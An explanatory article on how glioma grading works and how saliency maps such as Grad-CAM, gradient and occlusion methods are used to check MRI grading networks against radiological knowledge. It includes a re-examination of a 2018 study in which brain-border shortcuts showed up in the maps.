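# Checking MRI glioma-grading networks against radiological knowledge: tumour regions and sequence importance in saliency maps

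## What is a glioma grade, and what does MRI show of it?

Gliomas are the most common tumours that begin in the brain. They arise from its supporting cells and range from slow-growing tumours that a patient may live with for many years to glioblastoma, the most aggressive kind. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2019) report in *Artificial Intelligence in Glioma Imaging* that glioblastoma makes up about 45% of all gliomas and has a five-year survival rate of about 5%. A glioma's grade measures its malignancy. Pathologists assign the grade from tissue, but the patient has a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan first, and over the past decade researchers have trained neural networks to estimate the grade from the scan alone.

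A glioma-grading network outputs a grade without a reason, so developers often compute a saliency map, an image that scores each voxel (the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel) by its importance to the network's output. They then check whether the high scores fall on the tumour. If they do when the network outputs "high grade", the map agrees with what a radiologist would expect. This agreement does not establish that the network graded the tumour by features associated with malignancy. Judging that also requires knowing what the grade label means and how much of it a scan can show.

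### Grades and molecular markers

The World Health Organization (WHO) grades gliomas from 1 to 4. Traditionally, grade 1 meant a tumour that surgery alone could cure, and grade 4 meant one that kills quickly without effective treatment. Adult diffuse gliomas, which grow into the surrounding brain without a clear edge, start at grade 2. For decades pathologists determined the grade by examining tumour tissue under a microscope. Grade 3 tumours have more dividing cells than grade 2 tumours, and either necrosis (dead tissue) or microvascular proliferation (an overgrowth of small abnormal vessels) marks grade 4.

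The 2021 WHO classification, which is still current, made molecular markers part of both the diagnosis and the grade. Kurokawa, Takami and colleagues (2026), in *Imaging diagnosis of adult-type diffuse gliomas in the era of WHO CNS5*, describe its three adult types. The classification divides them first by whether the gene IDH, which encodes an enzyme of energy metabolism, is mutated. An IDH-mutant tumour that has also lost the chromosome arms 1p and 19q is an oligodendroglioma, grade 2 or 3. An IDH-mutant tumour that has not lost both arms is an astrocytoma, grade 2, 3 or 4. Glioblastoma has the normal ("wildtype") IDH gene and is always grade 4.

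Some molecular markers override the tumour's appearance under the microscope. An IDH-mutant astrocytoma that has lost both copies of the CDKN2A/B genes is grade 4 whatever its cells look like, according to the review *IDH-Mutant Diffuse Glioma*. An IDH-wildtype astrocytic tumour without necrosis or microvascular proliferation still counts as glioblastoma if it has a mutation in the TERT promoter, extra copies of the EGFR gene, or both a gain of chromosome 7 and a loss of chromosome 10. Radiologists call these tumours "molecular" glioblastomas. *The 2021 World Health Organization classification of gliomas* shows one in a 53-year-old man. The tissue looked like a grade 2 astrocytoma, but the TERT and EGFR findings made it a glioblastoma.

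Kurokawa and colleagues cite a cohort of 1,211 adult diffuse gliomas in which 40 were molecular glioblastomas, about one in 20 of all the glioblastomas. The definition of glioblastoma may change again, because an expert consortium has proposed in *cIMPACT-NOW update 11* (2026) that a TERT mutation alone should no longer be enough to classify a tumour that looks low-grade as a glioblastoma. The proposal is guidance ahead of the next WHO edition, not a formal change.

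Grade guides treatment, which ranges from watching and waiting to surgery with radiotherapy and chemotherapy. Guidelines typically reserve watching and waiting for IDH-mutant grade 2 tumours in patients under 40 who have no functional deficit and little or no tumour left after surgery (van den Bent, French and colleagues, 2024, *The biological significance of tumor grade, age, enhancement, and extent of resection*). Grade 2 IDH-mutant tumours also have a specific drug, vorasidenib, which lengthened the median time to progression or death from 11.1 to 27.7 months in a trial of patients without an enhancing lesion.

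Tumour type matters as much as grade. In the larger series collected by van den Bent and colleagues, survival after radiotherapy and chemotherapy was 11.4 to 11.8 years for grade 2 astrocytoma, 7.9 to 9.7 years for grade 3 astrocytoma, and 13.2 to 14.2 years for grade 3 oligodendroglioma. A network that classifies tumours only as low or high grade cannot fully separate these three groups.

### How good is the reference standard?

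Networks learn from pathologists' labels, which contain errors. Pereira, Meier and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic brain tumor grading from MRI data using convolutional neural networks*, call biopsy the gold standard but also invasive, slow and prone to sampling error. Sampling errors can occur because the needle takes only a small piece of a tumour that may differ from place to place. *Spatial heterogeneity in DNA methylation and chromosomal alterations in diffuse gliomas* includes a glioma with regions of different grades, which counted as grade 4 because the highest-grade region sets the grade of the whole tumour. If a surgeon had sampled only a lower-grade region, the label would have been wrong.

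Pathologists also disagree with one another, especially over whether a tumour is grade 2 or grade 3. In *Delineation of Grade II and III Gliomas Investigated by 7T MRI*, a small pilot study, three of the seven patients enrolled with a presumed grade 2 tumour turned out to have grade 3.

To lower the risk of missing the high-grade part of a tumour, surgeons aim for the area that looks worst on imaging, such as a focus of contrast enhancement. This is good practice, but it means the scan influences which tissue the pathologist examines, so the label used to validate a network is not wholly independent of the radiological signs. A non-enhancing tumour has no such target, and its high-grade part is probably easier to miss.

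### Where datasets draw the line

Most grading networks separate two classes, lower-grade glioma (LGG) and high-grade glioma (HGG), and the border between them varies. Much of the work uses BraTS (Brain Tumor Segmentation), a public series of datasets with four aligned MRI sequences per patient and expert outlines of the tumour. Jin and colleagues described it in 2019 as the largest public collection of glioma images. Pereira and colleagues used its 2017 training set, which covers 285 patients scanned before surgery. Of these, 210 had HGG and 75 had LGG, so a program that labelled every patient HGG would be 74% accurate.

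HGG in that set means glioblastoma, which leaves grade 3 on the LGG side. *Segmentation-Free Preoperative 3D MRI Classification of Low-Grade Versus High-Grade Glioma* (Andrianos, Kostopoulos and colleagues, 2026) also groups grades 2 and 3 against grade 4. Many clinical series instead count grade 3 as high-grade. Accuracy figures from the two conventions therefore measure different tasks, and a statement such as "low-grade gliomas rarely enhance" covers different tumours under each. Some tumours labelled LGG in 2017 would also be molecular glioblastomas under the 2021 rules.

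### The four sequences and the parts of a tumour

A sequence is one type of MRI image of the same brain. (Many papers say "modality".) BraTS and most grading networks use four:

| Sequence | What it shows | Typical look of a glioma |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Anatomy, with fluid dark | Darker than the brain around it |
| T1c | The T1 image again, after an injection of contrast agent | Bright where the blood-brain barrier leaks |
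| T2 | Water-rich tissue and free fluid, both bright | Tumour and swelling bright |
| FLAIR | A T2-type image that suppresses the signal of free fluid | Swelling and infiltrating tumour stand out beside dark ventricles |

These images define the usual subregions of a tumour. Enhancing tumour is the part that is brighter on T1c than on T1, because contrast agent has leaked out of damaged vessels. The necrotic core is dead tissue, dark on T1c and often enclosed by enhancing tumour. Oedema is swelling from excess water in the surrounding brain. It is bright on T2 and FLAIR and hard to distinguish from tumour cells that have spread into the same area. A tumour mask is the set of voxels that an expert or a segmentation program has marked as tumour. It may cover all of these regions or only some, so the meaning of "the saliency map falls on the tumour" depends on which regions the mask includes.

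Some information can be seen only by comparing two sequences. In the T2-FLAIR mismatch sign, a tumour is bright on T2 but mostly dark on FLAIR, except for a bright rim. Kurokawa and colleagues report a pooled specificity of 0.99 and sensitivity of 0.42 for IDH-mutant astrocytoma, so the sign rarely appears in other tumours but is absent in more than half of these. Because a radiologist needs both images to see the sign, it makes little sense to ask which of the two sequences is more important for it.

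### The signs of high grade

The "domain knowledge" used in later checks of networks is mostly a short list of tumour attributes. For HGG, Pereira and colleagues list contrast enhancement, a necrotic core, oedema, non-enhancing tumour and mass effect (the displacement of nearby structures such as the ventricles). They describe LGG as smaller and more diffuse, usually without enhancement and with less mass effect. The most characteristic appearance of HGG is an enhancing rim around a dark centre.

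Of the findings on the list, enhancement and haemorrhage had the strongest association with high grade when *Evaluation of glial tumors* compared MRI with histopathology, and the association remained after adjustment for the other findings. The proportion of the tumour that enhanced made no significant difference. Radiologists can also use evidence from outside the four standard sequences. Pereira and colleagues note that perfusion MRI, which measures blood flow, seems more informative about grade, but hospitals acquire it less widely.

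### How often the signs fail

Radiologists have counted enhancement more carefully than any other sign. In *Magnetic resonance imaging features differentiate histologic and molecular subtypes of glioblastoma*, Patel, Mayorov and colleagues (2026) had two neuroradiologists read the scans of 255 glioblastomas without knowing which were molecular. *Histological grade 2 and non-contrast-enhancing phenotype provide prognostic information* covers a second group of molecular glioblastomas, all with TERT mutations. For the lower grades, *Clinical and neuropathological criteria for distinguishing between IDH-mutant astrocytomas* applies the modern types, while the 7T pilot study cites two series that predate them.

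| Tumours | How many enhanced | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma by histology | 227 of 231 (98%) | Patel and colleagues |
| Molecular glioblastoma | 9 of 24 (38%) | Patel and colleagues |
| Molecular glioblastoma, TERT-mutant | 4 of 22 (18%) | *Histological grade 2 and non-contrast-enhancing phenotype provide prognostic information* |
| IDH-mutant astrocytoma, grade 3 | 17 (57%) | *Clinical and neuropathological criteria for distinguishing between IDH-mutant astrocytomas* |
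| IDH-mutant astrocytoma, grade 2 | 18 (30%) | *Clinical and neuropathological criteria for distinguishing between IDH-mutant astrocytomas* |
| Grade 2 glioma, older criteria | 143 of 927 (15%) | *Delineation of Grade II and III Gliomas Investigated by 7T MRI* |
| Low-grade glioma, older criteria | 33 of 71 (46%) | *Delineation of Grade II and III Gliomas Investigated by 7T MRI* |

Contrast enhancement as a sign of high grade almost always holds for classic glioblastoma but is unreliable for other gliomas. The reported share of low-grade tumours that enhance ranges from 15% to 46%, which is wide enough to suggest that the series differ in their patients, grading or definition of enhancement. Van den Bent and colleagues report similar ranges, with some enhancement in 20% to 50% of grade 2 astrocytomas and up to half of grade 2 oligodendrogliomas.

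The opposite error is just as well documented. Scott, Brasher and colleagues (2002), in *How often are nonenhancing supratentorial gliomas malignant?*, found 58 non-enhancing tumours among 314 gliomas in an unselected population, and about a third of the 58 were malignant. By the 7T study's counts for the same series, about 87% of the enhancing tumours were high-grade, compared with 77% of all the tumours, so enhancement raised the likelihood of high grade only modestly.

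Ring enhancement is a more specific sign than enhancement in general. Patel and colleagues saw it in 188 of the 231 histological glioblastomas and in only 3 of the 24 molecular ones. Van den Bent and colleagues also link it to grade 4 in IDH-mutant astrocytomas, although some grade 3 tumours have it. Oedema distinguished Patel and colleagues' two groups much less well, as it was present in 227 of the histological and 19 of the molecular glioblastomas.

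So a network could rely on the same enhancement that radiologists value, and produce saliency maps that look right on every ordinary case, yet still misgrade most molecular glioblastomas.

### From four images to one grade

Most of the networks in question are 3D convolutional networks. The program stacks the four aligned images as channels, much as a colour photograph stacks red, green and blue, so that every voxel carries four numbers. The first layer slides small filters through this volume. For one filter, the output at position *p* is typically

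$$h(p)=\max\Big(0,\; b+\sum_{s}\sum_{q} w_s(q)\,x_s(p+q)\Big)$$

where *s* runs over the four sequences, *q* over a small neighbourhood of voxels, *x* is image brightness, and the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training. With a neighbourhood of 3 × 3 × 3 voxels, each filter has 108 weights. Later layers apply the same operation to the outputs of earlier ones while the resolution shrinks, so that each value comes to depend on a larger part of the brain. In the network of Pereira and colleagues, an averaging step then reduces each remaining volume to a single number, and the last layers turn these numbers into a probability for each grade.

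The network combines the sequences in its first sum, so after that it has no separate "T1c part" that a developer could inspect. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels, and it can use any pattern that helps, including one outside the tumour.

Some of those patterns are shortcuts, features that predict the label in the available data but not in new patients or hospitals. If one hospital contributed mostly glioblastoma scans to a dataset and its scanner left a faint trace in the images, the trace would predict high grade in that dataset but not elsewhere. Shortcuts can also be simple features, and Pereira and colleagues found that their own network was using the border of the brain. An external test, on patients from a source not used in training, can reveal such a shortcut if the new source lacks it.

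Saliency maps are another way to look for shortcuts, as long as their plausibility is not confused with their faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses these terms for language software, but they apply equally to scans. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which here means how well the map agrees with what a radiologist expects. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the network uses. A map can have either quality without the other. A faithful map of a bad network may highlight the edge of the skull, and an unfaithful map may highlight the enhancing rim while the network relies on something else. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because people who already knew how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation.

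Comparing a saliency map with a tumour mask is open to the same objection, because the mask marks where an expert thinks the evidence should be. The comparison is also coarse, because a network that had learned little more than to measure size could still produce a map centred on the tumour. Size does differ between grades. In *The relationship between the expression of tumor matrix-metalloproteinase and the characteristics*, low-grade gliomas had a mean diameter of 34 mm and high-grade ones 53 mm. But such a network would misgrade a glioblastoma scanned early, while it was still small.

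## How is a saliency map computed on a 3D scan with four sequences?

A saliency map shows how a trained network's output for one patient depends on each part of that patient's scan. Computing the map does not change the network's weights. Most methods explain the score *y* that the network gives one class, such as HGG, just before it converts its scores into probabilities. Gradient methods use calculus to find how *y* responds to tiny changes in brightness. Grad-CAM combines the network's internal feature maps, and perturbation methods alter part of the scan and run the network again.

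### Gradient methods

The plain gradient map gives each voxel the slope of the score with respect to that voxel's brightness:

$$G_s(p)=\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_s(p)}$$

If the score's slope at one T1c voxel is 0.02, brightening that voxel by 0.1 units raises the score by about 0.002. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes the slopes for all voxels in one backward pass through the layers.

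A voxel's slope does not measure how much that voxel contributed to the output. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2023), in *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, note that a linear model has the same slopes for every input, so its gradient map would be identical for every patient. A common remedy, called input × gradient, is to multiply each slope by the voxel's brightness. Plain gradient maps are also noisy. Zeineldin, Karar and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability of deep neural networks for MRI analysis of brain tumors*, compared seven methods on glioma scans and considered the plain gradient less reliable because of this noise.

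SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging. The program makes *n* copies of the scan, adds different random noise to each, and averages the gradient maps:

$$\text{SmoothGrad}_s(p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}G_s(p)\Big|_{x+\varepsilon_j},\qquad \varepsilon_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

The developer has to choose the noise level σ. Very weak noise leaves the map almost unchanged, while very strong noise produces copies that no longer resemble brain scans. Zeineldin and colleagues thought SmoothGrad gave the best overall maps for grading, but they judged the maps by how they looked.

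Integrated gradients deals with a different problem, saturation. Suppose the score rises with the brightness of one voxel until the brightness reaches 1 and then stays flat, so that *y* = min(*x*, 1). At a brightness of 3 the slope is zero, and a plain gradient map would leave the voxel dark even though its brightness produced the whole score. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline image *x*⁰, moves towards the real scan in *K* small steps, and averages the slopes on the way:

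$$\text{IG}_s(p)=\big(x_s(p)-x^0_s(p)\big)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}G_s(p)\Big|_{x^0+\frac{k}{K}(x-x^0)}$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest. The average slope is 1/3, and multiplying it by the distance of 3 gives 1, which is how much the score rose. With enough steps, the values over all voxels and sequences add up to the difference between the scan's score and the baseline's score.

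Two related methods also use a baseline. DeepLIFT replaces each unit's slope with its average slope between the baseline and the scan, which takes only one backward pass. Gradient SHAP averages slopes at random points between the baseline and the scan.

### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced it as a variant of an older method called deconvolution. The difference lies in how each method treats a ReLU, the max(0, ·) operation at the end of a typical convolutional layer. As *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains, plain backpropagation blocks the signal at units whose output was zero in the forward pass. Deconvolution ignores the forward pass and blocks negative signals coming back from the layer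 above. Guided backpropagation applies both rules. With *f* for a unit's output and *R* for the signal arriving from above, the unit passes on

$$R'=\mathbf 1[f>0]\cdot\mathbf 1[R>0]\cdot R$$

where each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. Four invented units show the effect:

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output in the forward pass | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
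| Signal from the layer above | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Plain gradient passes on | 0.6 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Deconvolution passes on | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes on | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because the rule removes negative signals at every ReLU, the result is no longer the true gradient of the score. The maps are sharp and easy to read, but Pereira and colleagues note that they do not distinguish between classes, so a bright region could favour either HGG or LGG. When Zeineldin and colleagues applied the method to a network that outlines tumours, the maps highlighted the edges of the tumour's subregions more than the tumour itself.

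### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) proposed the method that glioma papers seem to use most. The method stops the backward pass at a convolutional layer, usually a late one. Late layers respond to more complex patterns than early ones but still record where each pattern occurred.

A convolutional layer outputs a set of feature maps *F*₁, *F*₂ and so on, one per filter. Pereira and colleagues extended Grad-CAM to three dimensions by averaging over all *N* voxels of each feature map. The program first gives every feature map a weight, the mean slope of the class score with respect to that map:

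$$a_l=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\sum_{k}\frac{\partial y}{\partial F_l(i,j,k)}$$

It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

$$E=\max\Big(\sum_l a_l F_l,\;0\Big)$$

In a small example, a layer has two feature maps of two voxels each, (4, 1) and (1, 5), and their weights for HGG are 0.5 and −0.2.

| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First map × 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Second map × −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
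| Sum | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| Grad-CAM map | 1.8 | 0 |

The second voxel has the strongest activity, 5, but this activity is in a feature that lowers the HGG score, so the voxel is dark in the HGG map. If the LGG score were the negative of the HGG score, both weights would change sign and the LGG map would be (0, 0.5). This is why Grad-CAM, unlike guided backpropagation, can give different maps for the two grades.

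The averaging in the first formula can lose information. A weight of 0.5 could come from slopes of 0.5 at both voxels or from slopes of 2 and −1, and the map would be the same. No information is lost in networks where the feature maps go straight into an average and then a single linear layer, because every voxel of a map has the same slope. Selvaraju and colleagues prove that in such networks Grad-CAM reduces to an older method, class activation mapping (CAM). At earlier layers the slopes can vary between voxels, and Grad-CAM ignores this variation.

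Guided Grad-CAM multiplies an enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, voxel by voxel. The product combines the fine detail of guided backpropagation with the class-specific regions of Grad-CAM.

### Perturbation methods

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network. The program hides a box *B* in sequence *s*, runs the network again and records how far the score falls:

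$$O_s(B)=y(x)-y(x\text{ with }B\text{ hidden in sequence }s)$$

It then slides the box across the volume and gives each voxel the average fall for the boxes that covered it. A large fall means the network relied on something in the box. The box size is a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. On photographs, Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found that 35 pixels balanced the two.

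Feature ablation replaces the sliding box with superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring voxels that look alike. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, ran both methods on each sequence separately. They filled occluded boxes with random noise with the sequence's mean and spread, and filled ablated superpixels with zeros.

Four other methods hide regions in more elaborate ways:

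- LIME hides many random combinations of regions and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. The coefficient of each region is its importance.
- Shapley value sampling adds regions back in random orders and averages the change each one makes, an idea that also works for whole sequences.
- Kernel SHAP estimates the same Shapley values by fitting a linear model, as LIME does.
- Feature permutation swaps a region with the corresponding region of other patients.

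### One map or four?

With MRI, it matters which sequence a network relied on, because radiologists expect to find certain signs on certain sequences. A colour photograph also has several channels, but people rarely ask whether a network recognised a dog from the red channel or the green one.

Grad-CAM cannot show which sequence mattered to a network that stacks the sequences as input channels. The first convolution sums the sequences, so every later feature map has one value per location instead of four. Suppose a filter adds the brightness of T1c and FLAIR. A voxel with 3 on T1c and 1 on FLAIR gives 4, and so does a voxel with 1 on T1c and 3 on FLAIR. Grad-CAM starts from the 4, so its map is the same in both cases. Jin and colleagues therefore copied the one Grad-CAM map to all four sequences to compare it with other methods. When a figure shows a Grad-CAM map over a T1c image and the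 colours cover the enhancing rim, the reader learns that the location mattered but not whether T1c did, because the same colours would appear over FLAIR.

Gradient methods continue the backward pass through the first convolution to the input, where the sequences are still separate. If δ*ₖ* is the signal that reaches filter *k* of the first layer, after the ReLU rule, the slope for one sequence is

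$$G_s(p)=\sum_k\sum_q w_{k,s}(q)\,\delta_k(p-q)$$

The four sequences share the signals δ*ₖ* and differ only in the weights *w*, so this last step gives four different maps. In the example above, with equal weights, the plain gradient would still be the same for T1c and FLAIR, while input × gradient would divide the credit between them 3 to 1 or 1 to 3.

Comparing the strength of these maps assumes the sequences have similar brightness scales. If a developer doubled all FLAIR values and halved the network's FLAIR weights, every output would stay the same but the FLAIR slopes would halve. Standardising each sequence before training removes most of these arbitrary differences in scale.

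Occlusion and feature ablation measure each sequence's effect separately if the program alters one sequence at a time. But they can understate a sequence's importance when another sequence shows the same feature. For example, hiding oedema on T2 may barely change the score if the network can still detect it on FLAIR.

A developer could also avoid the problem by giving the network a separate branch for each sequence. *A Hybrid CNN and ML Framework for Multi-modal Classification of Movement Disorders* (2026) describes a network with separate branches for different brain structures and computes a Grad-CAM map at the end of each branch. The same procedure would give a glioma network one map per sequence, as long as the chosen layer came before the branches join.

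### Choices that change the picture

The formulas leave several decisions to the developer, and two people who apply the same method to the same network can publish different pictures.

For Grad-CAM, the choice of layer probably matters most. Andrianos and colleagues give their 2026 network a volume of 240 × 240 × 180 voxels, but its last convolutional layer has 15 × 15 × 11 cells. Each cell covers a cube about 16 mm wide, so a low-grade glioma of average diameter (34 mm) would span about two cells, and a thin enhancing rim would fit inside one. They used the second-to-last layer to get a more detailed map. However, Selvaraju and colleagues found that, on photographs, Grad-CAM located objects progressively less well in earlier layers. Pereira and colleagues published maps from two layers, so readers can see how much the map depends on the layer.

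*SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) tested how well Grad-CAM locates tumours on two-dimensional brain images when the network's deepest layer has only 8 × 8 cells. Pituitary tumours covered 1.41% of the image on average, less than one cell, and the peak of the map fell inside the tumour in only 1.3% of cases. Low resolution doesn't fully explain the misses, because gliomas and meningiomas were similar in size (3.86% and 4.66% of the image, or about 2.5 and 3 cells), yet the peak fell inside 9.4% of the gliomas and 46.9% of the meningiomas.

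The program has to enlarge a small map by interpolation before laying it over a scan. *A Cascaded Framework with a Cross-Attention-Guided Mamba-CNN Model* (2026), on glioma segmentation, uses trilinear interpolation, which draws straight lines between neighbouring cells, while the movement disorder study uses cubic interpolation, which draws smooth curves. Neither method adds information. If two neighbouring cells have the values 1.8 and 0, trilinear interpolation puts 0.9 halfway between them, whatever the anatomy there. The smooth outline of a heatmap around a tumour may therefore come mostly from the enlargement.

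Most programs also rescale the map's values to run from 0 to 1. This discards the overall strength, so maps of (1.8, 0) and (0.018, 0) both become (1, 0). The segmentation paper processes the scan in patches, rescales each patch's map separately and reassembles the volume. A patch of healthy tissue with weak values can then look as bright as the patch that contains the tumour.

Setting negative values to zero makes maps tidier but can hide evidence that the network uses. The step helps when the aim is to locate an object. When Selvaraju and colleagues left out max(·, 0), the error in locating objects in photographs rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. But suppose a filter detects the T2-FLAIR mismatch sign by subtracting FLAIR from T2, and its output raises the LGG score. The slope is then positive for T2 and negative for FLAIR, so a gradient map without its negative values would show no contribution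 from FLAIR, although the filter needs both images. Jin and colleagues set negative values to zero for all sixteen of their methods because these values mean different things in different methods and users in their pilot study had difficulty interpreting them. They also capped the highest 1% of values, rescaled the map and smoothed it.

A threshold turns the map into a region to compare with a tumour mask. Selvaraju and colleagues kept every pixel above 15% of the maximum, so a single extreme value could shrink the region. Andrianos and colleagues kept voxels above the 90th percentile, so the region contains at most a tenth of the voxels counted, whatever the tumour's size. A tenth of their input volume is about one litre, far more than a glioma occupies. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the program counts the empty background and on how many voxels have a value of exactly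 zero.

The baseline matters for integrated gradients and for every method that hides part of the image. Zeineldin and colleagues describe their baseline as a black image of zeros. In a scan standardised to a mean of zero within the brain, however, zero is the brightness of average brain tissue. Integrated gradients with that baseline gives a voxel of exactly average brightness no importance, because the first factor in its formula is zero. Replacing a tumour with zeros in such a scan produces a smooth grey patch instead of a hole. Rahman and colleagues warn that perturbation maps depend heavily on such settings and that developers have no rigorous theory for choosing them.

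Journal figures show a 3D saliency map as 2D slices. A BraTS scan has 155 axial slices, and a figure that shows only the one through the middle of the tumour leaves out any high values in the others. Jin and colleagues avoided this in their survey of neurosurgeons by showing each map as a video that moved through all the slices.

### Computing cost

Jin and colleagues timed their sixteen methods on BraTS 2020 scans, mostly with a 3D network of six convolutional layers in mind:

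| Method | Mean seconds per scan | Separate map for each sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.6 | No |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.7 | Yes |
| Input × gradient | 1.7 | Yes |
| Plain gradient | 1.8 | Yes |
| Deconvolution | 1.8 | Yes |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 2.2 | Yes |
| DeepLIFT | 3.8 | Yes |
| Gradient SHAP | 6.8 | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | 12 | Yes |
| Feature permutation | 14 | No |
| Integrated gradients | 62 | Yes |
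| Feature ablation | 74 | Yes |
| Kernel SHAP | 194 | No |
| LIME | 341 | Yes |
| Occlusion | 989 | Yes |
| Shapley value sampling | 2,018 | Yes |

Computing a saliency map for one scan takes from under a second to more than half an hour, depending on the method. A backward pass gives the gradients for all voxels at once, while a perturbation method has to run the network again for every region it hides. Covering a 240 × 240 × 155 scan with separate boxes 20 voxels wide takes 1,152 boxes per sequence, or 4,608 runs for all four. Moving the box in steps of 10 voxels instead of 20 multiplies the number of runs by about eight. For a test set of 100 scans, Grad-CAM would need about a minute and Shapley value sampling 56 hours.

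Selvaraju and colleagues observed that Grad-CAM maps of photographs looked very similar to occlusion maps and took far less computation. Unlike occlusion, however, Grad-CAM does not give a separate map for each sequence when the scan's sequences are stacked. Guided backpropagation provides those maps in under two seconds. Pereira and colleagues used both Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation.

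## What did the 2018 saliency check of a 3D grading network find?

Earlier programs for grading gliomas from MRI needed a radiologist to outline parts of the tumour or choose slices. Pereira and colleagues wanted networks that could work from the 3D scan alone, and they used saliency maps to check the networks before trusting them. The maps showed a problem with how the group had prepared the scans, so the group changed the preparation, retrained the networks and compared the results.

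### Two networks and 57 test patients

Pereira and colleagues split the 285 BraTS patients at random into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, keeping the ratio of HGG to LGG the same in each set. The training set had 171 patients, only 45 with LGG. During training, they flipped and rotated the scans and varied their brightness to make up for the small number of patients. The test set had 57 patients, 42 with HGG and 15 with LGG.

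The researchers trained two networks of similar design. One took as input a box cropped around the whole brain, and the other a box cropped around the tumour. Both boxes were resized to 96 × 96 × 96 voxels. A separate segmentation network outlined the tumour, and the crop included a margin of 10 voxels on each side in case the outline was wrong. During training, the tumour boxes came from expert outlines instead.

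An adult brain is about 17 cm long, so each voxel of the whole-brain input is nearly 2 mm long and a thin enhancing rim is only a few voxels wide. The tumour box keeps more detail, but resizing it makes small and large tumours look similar in size, and it leaves out the ventricles unless the tumour is close to them. A saliency map for the tumour-box network will also usually fall on or near the tumour simply because the box contains little else.

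### The brain border

Before training, the group standardised each scan's brightness to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At first they calculated the mean and standard deviation over the whole image, as is common with photographs. But BraTS scans have the skull removed, and everything outside the brain has the value 0. The empty background therefore lowered the mean, and the background itself became negative after standardisation.

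An invented scan shows the effect. Suppose the brain fills a fifth of the image, with a mean brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 20:

| | Background | Average brain tissue | Standard deviation within the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scan | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Standardised over the whole image | −0.49 | 1.95 | 0.49 |
| Standardised inside the brain mask | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Standardising over the whole image produces a step of 2.44 from background to average tissue, five times the standard deviation within the brain. Standardising inside the brain mask instead removes this step on average.

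The guided backpropagation maps of the first networks were bright along the brain's edge. Pereira and colleagues saw no reason why the edge should predict grade in these data, and suspected that the steep change in brightness there was the cause. They standardised inside the brain mask instead, and the bright edge mostly disappeared from the maps. They judged this by eye and did not measure how much of each map's signal lay along the edge.

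The paper reports precision and recall for each grade, which is enough to work out the number of patients each network graded correctly:

| Input | Standardised over | HGG correct (of 42) | LGG correct (of 15) | All correct (of 57) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | Whole image | 39 | 12 | 51 (0.895) | 0.886 |
| Whole brain | Brain mask | 39 | 12 | 51 (0.895) | 0.891 |
| Tumour box | Whole image | 37 | 13 | 50 (0.877) | 0.884 |
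| Tumour box | Brain mask | 40 | 13 | 53 (0.930) | 0.984 |

The tumour-box network improved by three patients, all of them with HGG. The whole-brain network graded exactly as many patients correctly as before.

A difference of three patients is too small to rule out chance. McNemar's test, the usual way to compare two programs on the same patients, counts only the patients that one program gets right and the other gets wrong. Even if the new network corrected three errors and made no new ones, the two-sided *p*-value would be 0.25. The paper also gives only one result per setting, so it does not show how much the accuracy would vary if the network were retrained from a different random start.

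The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) changed more than the accuracy. It equals the share of HGG–LGG pairs in which the network gives the HGG patient the higher score for HGG. The test set has 42 × 15 = 630 such pairs, and the number ranked correctly rose from 557 to 620. This is better evidence of an improvement than the accuracy, but it depends on few patients. Each LGG patient belongs to 42 pairs, so large changes in the scores of two LGG patients could account for the entire increase of 63 pairs.

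### Was the border a shortcut?

Pereira and colleagues described the border effect as a spurious pattern the network had learned, or a shortcut. Their saliency maps are consistent with this explanation, but the accuracy figures do not clearly support it.

Removing the border neither lowered nor raised the whole-brain network's accuracy. Accuracy should have fallen if the network had relied on a border shortcut that also worked in the BraTS test patients, and risen if the border had been a harmful distraction. It improved instead in the tumour-box network, whose input includes the brain's edge only where the tumour lies near the surface.

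The new standardisation changed the brightness of tissue as well as the border. When the program standardises over the whole image, tissue brightness depends on how much background surrounds the brain. Average tissue has the value 1.95 in the invented scan, but it would have the value 1.69 in a patient with the same tissue and a brain that fills a quarter of the image. Standardising inside the mask removes this variation between patients, which could have helped the tumour-box network whether or not it had used the border.

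Guided backpropagation also tends to highlight sharp edges, so a bright border in the map may partly reflect the method. Pereira and colleagues did not run the more direct test of altering or hiding the border in the test scans and checking whether the grades change.

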